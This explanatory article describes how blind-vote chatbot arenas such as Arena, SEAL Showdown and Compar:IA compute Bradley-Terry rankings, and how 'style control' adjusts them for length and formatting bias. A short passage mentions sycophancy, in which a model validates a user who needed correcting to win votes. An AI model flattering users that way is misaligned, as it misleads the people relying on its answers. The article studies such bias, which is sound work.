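# Style, length and formatting biases in crowdsourced chatbot preference votes

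## How blind votes become a model's score

A chatbot arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site's operator combines the votes into a public ranking of models. The largest arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Voters may prefer an answer because it is correct, but also because it is long, neatly formatted, friendly or flattering. Researchers, including some at the arenas themselves, have been trying to work out how much of a model's score comes from each of these qualities.

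### One battle

Suppose a visitor types "how do I bleed a radiator?" into Arena. The site sends the question to two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor reads as much as they like, then votes for one of four options: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, or both are bad. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Arenas call each comparison a battle, and a vote that picks a winner is a decisive vote.

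*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains this design. The site suggests no questions, so that the prompts resemble what people really ask. Visitors who cannot choose may ask both models more questions before voting, but most don't, and the first 243,000 or so conversations averaged 1.3 turns. The site gives no instructions on what "better" means. Chiang and colleagues thought it would be too hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading rubric consistently, so they asked voters to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one.

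Arena does not count votes cast after the models' names appear towards the ranking, according to its *FAQ*. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic" that would reveal a model's identity. These measures remove most of the effect of brand loyalty, but visitors can still see how the text looks when they vote.

The procedure varies between arenas. On SEAL Showdown, run by the AI data company Scale AI, the comparison interrupts an ongoing chat. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), one answer comes from the model the user was talking to and the other from a challenger model. The option "both good" replaces "tie".

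### From votes to points

A plain win rate would be a poor way to rank the models, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena and Showdown both use the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one strength number and predicts each battle from the difference between two of them. If the strengths of models A and B are β<sub>A</sub> and β<sub>B</sub>, then

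$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and the further A pulls ahead, the closer the probability comes to 1.

The formula is easier to handle in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a model that wins three battles in four has odds of 3 to 1. The log odds are the natural logarithm of that number, here about 1.1. They are zero for an even match, positive for a favourite and negative for an underdog. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of A beating B are β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>, so separate influences on a vote can be added together. For example, an advantage of 0.5 from one source and a handicap of 0.2 from another give a net advantage of 0.3.

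Arenas publish the strengths on a scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The odds for any lead are 10 raised to the power of the lead divided by 400. For a lead of 100 points, this is 10 to the power 0.25, or odds of about 1.78 to 1, so the stronger model should win 1.78 ÷ 2.78 of the battles, or 64%.

| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning | Log odds |
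|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 to 1 | 50.7% | 0.03 |
| 20 | 1.12 to 1 | 52.9% | 0.12 |
| 35 | 1.22 to 1 | 55.0% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% | 1.15 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 2.30 |

Among the top models, the small leads in this table are the ones that matter. On November 18, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for text with 1,526 points, five ahead of the next model and 35 ahead of the fifteenth. By the formula, the leader should beat the fifteenth-placed model in only 55 battles out of 100. A quirk of taste that moved a model's score by 20 points would change about three votes in 100, enough to drop the leader to fifth.

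A computer estimates the models' strengths by finding the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 battles and B beats C in 64 of 100. Those results alone would put A 100 points above B and B 100 above C, which predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. If A wins only 70 of 100 battles against C, no three numbers fit all the results exactly. The best fit has gaps of about 83 points, which predict that A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% and A beats C 72%. One number per model also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chiang and colleagues accept that the statistical model is an approximation and use error estimates that remain valid in large samples even when its assumptions fail.

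Arena, then called LMArena, said in 2025 that it shows new and top-voted models more often than the rest. The method in Chiang and colleagues' paper makes up for uneven sampling by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs. Showdown counts a tie as half a win for each side. Each score has a margin of error. Under Chiang and colleagues' rule, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own, so two models whose margins overlap may share a place.

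The formula can also account for influences unrelated to either model's strength, which is one reason Arena gives for choosing it. Since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began to count the votes from them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression (the fitting of the formula to the votes), so that part of a win could be credited to the position on the screen or to the company match. Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting, works the same way.

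An extra hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) is hard to compare with an extra heading, so analysts measure differences in length and formatting in standard deviations. A standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance of a set of numbers from their average. Suppose the difference in length between two answers averages zero across all battles, with a standard deviation of 300 tokens. If each standard deviation of extra length added 0.1 to the log odds of winning, answers 300 tokens longer than their rivals would win 52.5% of battles between otherwise equal models, the same edge as a lead of 17 points.

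### The arenas and what hangs on them

Arena started as a research experiment by doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Its November 2026 text ranking covers 422 models and is based on 9.2 million votes. Arena also ranks models on images, video, web development and other tasks. Arena (2026) counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users across the whole platform in June 2026.

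Showdown opened in September 2025 with 13 models. Its voters are verified users of Scale's chat application, with one account each. Their median age is 31, nearly nine in ten have a college degree, and about 60% had taken part in three battles or fewer. The French government runs a third blind-comparison site, Compar:IA, for a mainly French-speaking public.

Developers watch these rankings closely, especially Arena's. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that investors were by then using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. Developers also test unreleased models on the site under codenames, see how voters respond and decide what to release. Arena gives them some of the votes and prompts. It also sells evaluations, a business that reached an annualised $100 million by June 2026. LMArena said developers could learn from a test, among other things, which phrasing sounds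 more helpful and "what tone feels more human". The company approves of developers tuning their models to the preferences of millions of people, but whether this is good depends on what those people prefer. If voters reward bold type, for example, developers have both the motive and the data to use more of it.

### What a vote leaves out

The record of a battle includes the conversation, the two models' names and the vote, but not the reason for the vote. One visitor may choose the second radiator answer because the first doesn't mention turning the heating off. Another may choose it for its tidy headings, and a third for its cheerful opening. All three votes raise the winner's score by the same amount. The vote also doesn't show how strong the preference was, since a visitor who barely prefers one answer presses the same button as one who finds the other useless.

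The record also doesn't show whether anyone checked the answer. Our visitor will probably vote before trying the advice on the radiator, and find out later whether it worked. LMArena argues that its votes are high quality because volunteers judge answers to their own questions, out of real interest and without pay or pressure to vote when unsure. This is a fair point about motive, but people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to spot a confident mistake. Someone who asks for a poem or a friendlier email is better placed to judge, because the reader's reaction is much of what counts.

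The vote does not show how much of either answer the visitor read. A visitor may read both to the end or only glance at the first screen of each, in which case they notice the layout before the argument.

With millions of votes, errors from careless clicking mostly cancel out, leaving a little noise. Arena also removes votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. But a preference that most voters share does not cancel out. If voters on the whole prefer longer answers, models that write at length will score higher, and more votes will only measure that preference more precisely.

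### Presentation and substance

An answer's substance includes whether its claims are true, its code runs and it covers what the question needs. Its presentation includes length, headings, lists, bold type, emoji and tone. Arena has illustrated the difference with a model that is great at code and at factual, unbiased answers but writes tersely. Such a model may lose votes to one that knows less but writes more attractively, and its score would then understate its ability.

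The line between style and substance depends on the question. Suppose two answers give the same six correct steps for bleeding a radiator, one in a paragraph and the other in a numbered list. Their substance is the same, but the list is the better answer for someone kneeling by the radiator and looking back at the screen to find step four. Now suppose the question is why the radiator is cold at the top. One sentence is enough (air has collected there), and spreading it over six numbered points adds nothing useful. A program that counts list items gets six in both cases, so the count doesn't show that voters who preferred the list had a practical reason in the first case and perhaps none in the second.

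Length and tone raise the same difficulty. Extra words may be padding, or they may be the warning about turning the heating off. "It is certainly trapped air" and "it is probably trapped air" differ in both tone and meaning, and only one of them may be justified. The hardest case is sycophancy, where a model agrees with or validates a user who needed correcting, because it can please a voter as a warm tone does but also changes what the answer says.

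People who use the rankings will also want different things from them. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday conversation may welcome a score that rewards pleasant, readable, well-formatted answers. A company that wants a model to write code no human will read has little use for the part of the score that reflects these qualities.

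## How style control adjusts the scores

In August 2024 Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who worked on Chatbot Arena, published the method behind style control in *Does style matter?*, a post by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time. The post opens by noting that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on the site, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested.

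Style control treats a longer answer much the way sports statisticians treat playing at home. A home team wins more often than its strength alone would predict, so the statistician adds one number for home advantage and estimates it from all the season's matches. The teams' estimated strengths then no longer depend on who played where. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, a statistical software guide, lists home advantage as one extension of the Bradley-Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did the same for style, so a difference in length gets its own score alongside the models' scores.

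### Measuring a difference in style

A program counts the tokens, headings, bold spans and list items in each answer. The formatting is easy to count because chatbots write in markdown, a notation that marks a heading with a hash sign and bold type with double asterisks. For each of the four features, the program divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

$$d = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

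Here f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub> are the counts for answers A and B, such as their lengths in tokens. The result is 0 when the counts are equal, approaches 1 when A's count is much larger, and approaches −1 when B's is.

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths because the same gap is proportionally larger between short answers than between long ones. A 20-token gap gives 0.33 when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500. The result depends only on the ratio of the lengths, so an answer twice as long as its rival always gets 0.33 and one three times as long always gets 0.5.

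The method had a forerunner in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model takes the voter's place and picks the better of two answers. Dubois and colleagues had already added a correction for length there, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. As LMSYS gives it, their formula is

$$\tanh\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gap between the two answers. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. This formula responds to the gap in tokens and ignores how long the answers are. The table compares the two measures, assuming for the example that σ is 300 tokens.

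| Lengths in tokens | Difference over sum (Arena) | tanh form (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 600 and 300 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 3,300 and 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

Each formula depends on an assumption about what readers notice. A relative measure seems better suited to Arena, where visitors want anything from a single fact to an essay. But when answers are very long, Arena's measure counts 300 extra tokens as almost no difference, even though they add a few more paragraphs to read.

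Formatting counts are often small, so dividing by the sum makes the measure for headings, bold and lists depend heavily on whether only one of the two answers uses the device. An answer with one bold phrase against an answer with none gets (1 − 0) ÷ (1 + 0) = 1, the highest possible value. Twenty bold phrases against none also get 1, while twenty against ten get only 0.33. If neither answer has any headings, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the sensible value is 0 because the answers don't differ.

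The last step is to normalise each feature so that its differences across all battles have a standard deviation of 1. I will call the normalised difference z. For length, z = 1 means answer A is longer than answer B by one standard deviation of the length differences in Arena's battles.

### Estimating strength and style together

The plain Bradley-Terry model predicts each battle from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds four terms to that difference:

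$$\text{log odds that A wins} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

The z's are the normalised differences in length, headings, bold and lists. The γ's are the style coefficients, and each gives the change in the log odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. Every model has its own β, but all models share the four γ's.

A computer estimates all these numbers together by logistic regression, the same procedure that produces the raw ranking. It looks for the values that make this average as small as possible:

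$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

There are n battles. For battle i, p<sub>i</sub> is the predicted chance that the left-hand model wins, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. Each battle adds a penalty that depends on the predicted chance of the actual result. The penalty is 0.22 if that chance was 80%, and 1.61 if it was 20%. In practice, Arena also weights the battles to correct for uneven sampling, as it does for the raw ranking.

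A hypothetical example shows how the regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength. Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles, and their answers differ in style only in length. A's answer is longer by one standard deviation in 800 battles, and A wins 60% of them. B's answer is longer by the same amount in the other 200, and A wins 50% of them. Overall, A wins 58% of the battles, which puts it 56 points ahead in the raw ranking.

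With a length term, the formula has to match two sets of log odds:

- β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ = 0.405 when A's answer is longer (a 60% chance)
- β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> − γ = 0 when B's answer is longer (a 50% chance)

Both equations hold if β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> and γ are each about 0.203. A's adjusted lead is therefore 35 points. The other 21 points of its raw lead came from writing the longer answer in most battles.

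The regression can separate A's strength from the effect of length using these two models' battles because B wrote more in 200 of them. If A's answer had been longer by the same amount every time, separating the two would have required battles between other models and the assumption that extra length gives every model the same advantage.

The adjusted scores are the β's, which predict how people would vote if the two answers had the same measured style, meaning that all four z's were zero. Style control does not discard any votes or shorten any answers.

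Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) reports that the site set the scale by fixing one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. A model's adjusted score can therefore differ from its raw score partly because of how Mixtral writes. A model's lead over a particular rival is a better basis for comparing the raw and adjusted rankings.

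### One battle, worked through

Suppose two equally strong models explain how to bleed a radiator, A in 600 tokens and B in 300, with the same formatting. The difference in length divided by the total length is 300 ÷ 900, or 0.33. Assume this is one standard deviation, so z = 1. In 2024, LMSYS estimated the length coefficient at 0.249 and each of the three formatting coefficients at 0.031 or less.

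The models are equal, so β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> is zero and the log odds that A wins are 0.249. The odds are e to the power 0.249, or about 1.28 to 1, which gives A a 56% chance of winning. Multiplying log odds by 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 174, converts them to points, so A's extra length is equivalent to 43 points.

Now suppose that B, the terser model, is 100 points stronger. Its strength adds 0.576 to its log odds and its shorter answer subtracts 0.249, leaving 0.327. B should win 58% of such battles instead of 64%. If B loses one, its score drops a little less in the adjusted ranking than in the raw ranking, because the adjusted formula already includes the effect of A's longer answer.

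The next table gives the advantage for other lengths, under the same assumption about the standard deviation.

| Length of A's answer compared with B's | Difference over sum | Advantage in points | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% longer | 0.02 | 3 | 50.4% |
| 1.5 times as long | 0.20 | 26 | 53.7% |
| Twice as long | 0.33 | 43 | 56.2% |
| 3 times as long | 0.50 | 65 | 59.2% |
| 10 times as long | 0.82 | 106 | 64.8% |

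The advantage grows more slowly as the length ratio rises, and it never reaches 130 points, the value it would have if the difference in length divided by the sum equaled 1. But it never becomes a disadvantage under this formula, so if voters like a three-paragraph answer but lose patience with a thirty-paragraph one, a single length coefficient cannot show it.

A 43-point gain is larger than the 35-point gap between first and fifteenth place in Arena's November 2026 text ranking. A model would gain that much overall only if it wrote twice as much as its opponents in every battle and voters still responded to length as they did in 2024.

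### Why the units matter

The size of a style coefficient depends on its unit. In the worked battle, length has a coefficient of 0.249 per standard deviation. Without the normalising step, the coefficient would be 0.747 but the predictions would be the same. The coefficient triples because one unit of difference over sum equals three standard deviations.

Comparing raw coefficients can be misleading when features are measured in different units. Suppose a regression on plain counts gave coefficients of 0.0008 per token and 0.02 per heading. The heading coefficient would be 25 times as large, but answers often differ by hundreds of tokens and by only two or three headings. A gap of 300 tokens would add 0.24 to the log odds, while a gap of three headings would add only 0.06.

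Even normalised coefficients depend on the battles they come from. If models became more alike in length, so that the standard deviation fell from 0.33 to 0.20, the length coefficient would drop from 0.249 to 0.149, even though doubling an answer's length would still add 43 points. Comparing the two coefficients might wrongly suggest that voters had come to care less about length. Comparisons between arenas, or between Arena's measure and AlpacaEval's, can mislead in the same way.

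The length coefficient also depends on which other style features are in the regression. LMSYS got 0.267 when length was the only style feature and 0.249 with the formatting counts included. Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so the length coefficient included part of the effect of formatting when the regression had no separate terms for it.

### From an option to the default

In 2024, LMSYS published the adjusted ranking as an extra view beside the raw one. It covered all prompts together and a set of hard prompts, and LMSYS planned to extend it to the other categories. When the site relaunched in May 2025, LMArena listed style control as a feature but did not describe it as the default. It had become the default by August 26, 2025, when a changelog entry listed search as an exception. In December 2025, Arena had an unadjusted text ranking at a separate address containing "no-style-control".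 LLM Reference, a site that tracks model scores, still labelled the adjusted text ranking the default view in October 2026.

Arena made the search exception less than three weeks after it opened the search ranking, which covers models that look things up on the web before they answer. It had noticed that style affected search votes differently from votes in ordinary chat, though it did not say how, and it went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model while it studied the difference. Voters may be responding to the number and quality of an answer's citations, which the four style features leave out. The changelog lists no return to style control as the default for search up to October 26, 2026.

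Both versions of the search ranking are still available, however. In 2026 Arena released its ranking history as a public dataset, which includes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. The rankings for web development, images and video have only one version.

Outsiders can also run the calculation. LMArena released its ranking code as Arena-Rank, a free software package that fits the Bradley-Terry model with or without extra features and includes an example that produces the style-controlled ranking. A set of 140,000 conversations that LMArena published in 2025 includes the token and markdown counts that style control needs. Researchers can therefore drop a feature, add a new one or try a different formula and see which models move in the ranking. They cannot fully check the published scores, because Arena releases only a fraction of its data, as Arena's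 *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges.

### The same method for other biases

In May 2026 Arena used the technique on the two biases in battles started inside one-model chats, towards the left-hand answer and towards the company behind the earlier conversation. With a term for each, the formula becomes

$$\text{log odds that A wins} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z + \delta\, u + \kappa\, s$$

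where γ · z stands for the four style terms and A is the model on the left. The value of u is 1 if the battle began inside a one-model chat and 0 otherwise, so δ measures the advantage of the left side in those battles. The simplest way to code the company match is to set s to 1 if only A comes from the earlier model's developer, −1 if only B does, and 0 in all other cases. Arena applies the two corrections to text, vision, search and documents.

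Removing the left side's advantage is easy to justify, because an answer does not get better by appearing there. The case for removing the company-match advantage is less clear. Since its 2025 redesign, the site has let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that both see the previous winner's answer. LMArena found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse from the second vote onwards, but that the drop from the first vote to the second was much smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. OpenAI's models showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Arena's correction removes the advantage whether voters simply like a consistent voice or a model is really better at continuing a conversation that a related model began.

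### What Arena adjusts for now

Style control appears to still use its original four features. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues tried adding emoji and tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and promised to bring this "sentiment control" to every category of the ranking soon. But Arena says its changelog covers every change of method since July 2025, and no entry adds emoji or tone. An earlier change would not appear there, but the vote records that LMArena released that summer list only token and markdown counts for style control. In October 2026, Arena's *How It Works* still listed style control and sentiment control as separate analyses.

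The method can also adjust for features other than these four. LMSYS suggested that it could count words typical of refusals, or use features that a language model extracts from the answers. Scale AI adjusts Showdown's scores for length, markdown and loading time, since a slow answer may annoy voters regardless of its content. Each arena has to decide which influences to remove, and LMSYS acknowledges that this is partly a matter of interpretation. Arena doesn't adjust for warm greetings or emoji, so a model keeps any votes they win, except where they come with extra length or formatting.

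## What the adjustment can and cannot separate

Style control can estimate how much more often longer answers win, but it can't explain why. Voters may choose a long answer because its length impresses them or because it contains more correct and useful information. The votes don't record the reason, so the regression gives the same result in both cases.

### Two explanations for the same votes

Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles. In 500 of them A writes a much longer answer than B and wins 75% of the time. In the other 500 the answers are equally long and each model wins half. Overall A wins 62.5% of the battles, which gives it a raw lead of 89 points.

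A's adjusted lead is zero. The two models split the equal-length battles evenly, so their strengths must be equal, and the length term must account for all of A's advantage in the other battles, where it adds 1.10 to A's log odds.

Perhaps both models can supply the same information, but A pads half its answers with restatements and general advice that voters mistake for thoroughness. In that case A is no better than B, and zero is the correct estimate of the difference between them.

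But perhaps A gives more informative answers than B on half the topics. When a user asks why a radiator stays cold, B mentions trapped air, while A also explains how to check for a stuck valve. That explanation makes A's answer longer, and it is also why voters choose A. In this case, A's 89 points reflect better answers, and the adjusted ranking hides a real advantage.

The truth could also lie in between, as in the middle row of this table.

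| Why A wins 75% when it writes more | Fair lead | Raw lead | Adjusted lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone impresses voters | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Content alone would win 65%, and length adds the rest | 53 | 89 | 0 |
| Voters reward only the extra content | 89 | 89 | 0 |

More votes wouldn't settle the question, and the formula's separate strength term for each model doesn't either. That term captures the advantage a model has in every battle, but A's extra knowledge and extra length appear together in some battles and not in others.

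Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found the same ambiguity in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French arena, in *What Wins a Vote?*. Models that used more bold, lists and headings tended to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Voters may like formatting, or better models may organise their answers better. The heaviest formatters lost the most after the adjustment, with a correlation of −0.98, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this confirms only that the adjustment works as designed.

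Longer answers are often better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared answers built at three quality levels for 30 tasks, and the longer answer was the better one in 99.3% of comparisons. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones, but an answer pasted three times usually lost to the original. Length seems to have helped mainly by adding information, at least with an AI judge, which doesn't skim as a hurried voter might.

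A developer could even exploit the ambiguity. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact those that were much better than the rival's and about as long. A simple length correction attributed the losses to brevity and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large length coefficients lowered it to 12.2%. The trick should work less well on Arena, where hundreds of models share one length coefficient and a single model's truncated answers would barely change it.

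### Confounders and mediators

Writing out the steps of a calculation makes an answer longer and also more likely to be correct. For example, someone asks when a train that leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes will arrive. One model writes that an hour takes it to 15:50 and another 35 minutes to 16:25. The other replies only "16:15", which is wrong.

The worked steps confound an estimate of whether length by itself wins votes, because they affect both the length and the vote. LMSYS gave worked reasoning as an example of a confounder that its analysis might miss. If the regression has no term for it, the regression attributes to length votes that people cast because the arrival time was correct.

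When the question is which model is better, the worked steps are a mediator, something through which a cause produces its effect. The better model works through the problem, gets the right time and wins the vote, and a fair comparison should keep that advantage. But the steps also make the answer longer, and adjusting for a by-product of a mediator removes part of the mediator's effect, as Smit, Boroumand and colleagues explain in *Not always towards the null* (2026), an epidemiology paper. If a cause works entirely through one mediator, adjusting for that mediator reduces the cause's estimated effect to zero. This is how A loses all 89 points in the toy case even when its extra content has earned them.

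Adjusting for a mediator can also exaggerate a difference. In a simulation by Smit and colleagues, more educated women had a breast cancer risk 2 percentage points higher than that of other women. Adjusting for smoking raised the gap to 13 points because it removed the benefit educated women got from smoking less. Similarly, a model skilled enough to answer in few words may lose votes for brevity, and style control offsets that loss. Whether this corrects the score or inflates it depends on whether voters had good reason to want more words.

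Dubois and colleagues explicitly treat length as an "undesirable" mediator. They want the direct effect, the advantage that remains when both answers have the same length. *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that logistic regression with a single mediator estimates this direct effect, not the total effect. But the regression doesn't specify how the lengths become equal. A could leave out the stuck valve, or B could add a paragraph of padding, and voters would be unlikely to judge the two resulting battles the same way.

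### Features that occur together

If differences in length, bold type and list items always rose and fell together, a regression could not separate their effects. A coefficient of 0.2 for length and zero for bold would predict the same votes as 0.1 for each, or as 0.2 for bold alone. Statisticians call this collinearity. In real votes the features sometimes vary separately, and only those battles make it possible to estimate each effect. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111; with length included, it fell to 0.031. The French estimates also shrink as analysts add features.

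A formula can predict ordinary battles well without having separated the features. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) tested this with reward models, programs that learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The preferences were artificial and depended on how truthful an answer was and how well it followed instructions. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, the models predicted 67.6% of cases like those in training correctly, but only 57.8% of cases in which the answer that was better on one quality tended to be worse on the other. With uncorrelated training data, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%.

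A related difficulty arises when a model always uses the same amount of bold, because it has no plain answers to compare with the bold ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes this problem in AlpacaEval, which estimates a separate length effect for each model and so needs both long and short answers from each. Arena avoids it by using the same coefficients for every model, but if a model that always uses bold gains more from it than the average model does, the extra gain stays in its strength score.

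### What the style features leave out

Style control can leave the full effect of an unmeasured habit in a model's score. Suppose a warm tone adds 0.20 to the log odds of winning, and one model is warm in every answer. If its length and formatting are average, it keeps a 35-point advantage after style control. Tone seems to have affected some scores, since Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose when Chen and colleagues added tone and emoji to the regression.

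If warm answers also tend to be longer, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of warmth. Style control then subtracts too much from the score of a model that is long-winded but cold. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French arena, mentions other possible influences, including the opening lines of an answer and how quickly it appears, neither of which has a term in Arena's formula.

### One average for everyone

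Suppose half of Arena's voters like long answers and half dislike them equally strongly, with length coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5. Between equally good models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 62% of the votes from the first group and 38% from the second. Style control fits a single length coefficient to all votes. Here that coefficient would be zero, so the adjustment would change nothing even though length influences every voter.

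The effect of code blocks, which set program code apart from the text, may depend on the task. Zilinskas and colleagues found that having one standard deviation more code blocks than the opposing response was associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Across all tasks, the association was close to zero. They sorted the prompts with a rough keyword method, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

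Visitors also choose their own questions, so the kind of answer is correlated with the kind of reader. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, get detailed answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A regression on such votes may suggest that readers in general prefer detail, when the preference is mainly among those who asked for it. The experts' background is a confounder, and analysts cannot detect it from token or heading counts.

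### The case for publishing an adjusted ranking

LMSYS described style control as a first step, called its analysis observational, and said that a link between length and quality might distort it. Chen and colleagues gave the same warning about positive tone. LMSYS also wrote that it could now separate the effect of style from that of content, which is too strong a claim for an observational method.

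The adjustment makes a score harder to manipulate by telling the model to write longer answers. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, told one of Meta's Llama models to give more detail, and its raw score from an AI judge rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the model scored 41.7 without the instruction and 39.8 with it. The instruction hadn't taught the model anything, so there is a good case for not rewarding it, although some of the added detail may have been useful.

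Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and the adjusted rankings and treating the difference as a sensitivity test, a check on how far a result depends on a debatable choice. This seems the most defensible use of style control. In LMSYS's 2024 figures, ChatGPT-4o stayed first whether the adjustment covered length, formatting, both or neither, but Claude 3 Opus's position depended heavily on that choice. It was 16th in the raw ranking, 14th after adjusting for length alone, 8th for formatting alone and 10th for both.

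The true score may not lie between the raw and adjusted scores, because unmeasured tone could push both too high. A very small difference between the two scores may also have nothing to do with a model's style. Suppose one model is 174 points stronger than another and each writes the longer answer half the time, by one standard deviation. With the 2024 length coefficient of 0.249, the raw lead would be about 171 points, because a longer answer raises the stronger model's win rate slightly less than a shorter one lowers it.

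### What a randomised design would add

LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials on length and markdown. To rank AI agents, Arena already assigns their components at random and compares results such as task success.

To measure the effect of formatting, the site could randomly show visitors model A's answer either with its bold type and headings or as plain text. Both versions would have the same words, so apart from chance, any difference in A's win rate would come from the formatting. If formatting raised that rate from 54% to 58%, about 2,400 battles with each version, a small fraction of the millions of votes Arena collects, would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

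A similar trial could settle the toy case. Editors would shorten A's long answers without dropping any points, and the site would show the long or the short version at random. If the short versions won only 50% of their battles, voters had favored A's answers for their length, whereas a win rate still at 75% would show that they had favored the content.

Shortening an answer without changing anything else is difficult. *JudgmentBench* had answers rewritten to reverse which one was longer, but cautions that rewriting to a word count may also change their quality.

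Randomizing the style of answers on Arena would measure style's effect on votes only for people reading answers to their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random allocation of prompts and answers across a representative population as the gold standard, because it breaks the link between who writes a prompt and who judges the answers. But people would then judge answers to questions they hadn't asked, and the votes would lose the personal interest that LMArena considers one of their strengths.

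## Vote records on length and markdown

Researchers have counted the tokens and formatting marks in each pair of answers in past battles from Arena (both text and image), Showdown and Compar:IA to see which features correlate with winning. Longer answers win more often on all three sites. The results for formatting vary more, partly because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long.

### The 2024 estimates

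LMSYS made the earliest of these analyses in August 2024. It fitted the regression with three different sets of style features and got these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression includes all the variables, length matters far more than formatting. An answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival in lists, headings and bold together would gain 0.074 in log odds, or 13 points, compared with 43 points for one standard deviation of extra length. In the regression without length, the same formatting would add 37 points, so controlling for length removes about two-thirds of the apparent preference for formatting. LMSYS gave no margins of error, and the order of the three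 small formatting coefficients may be due to chance.

Even so, formatting made a large difference to some models' places in the ranking:

| Model | Raw | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
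| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

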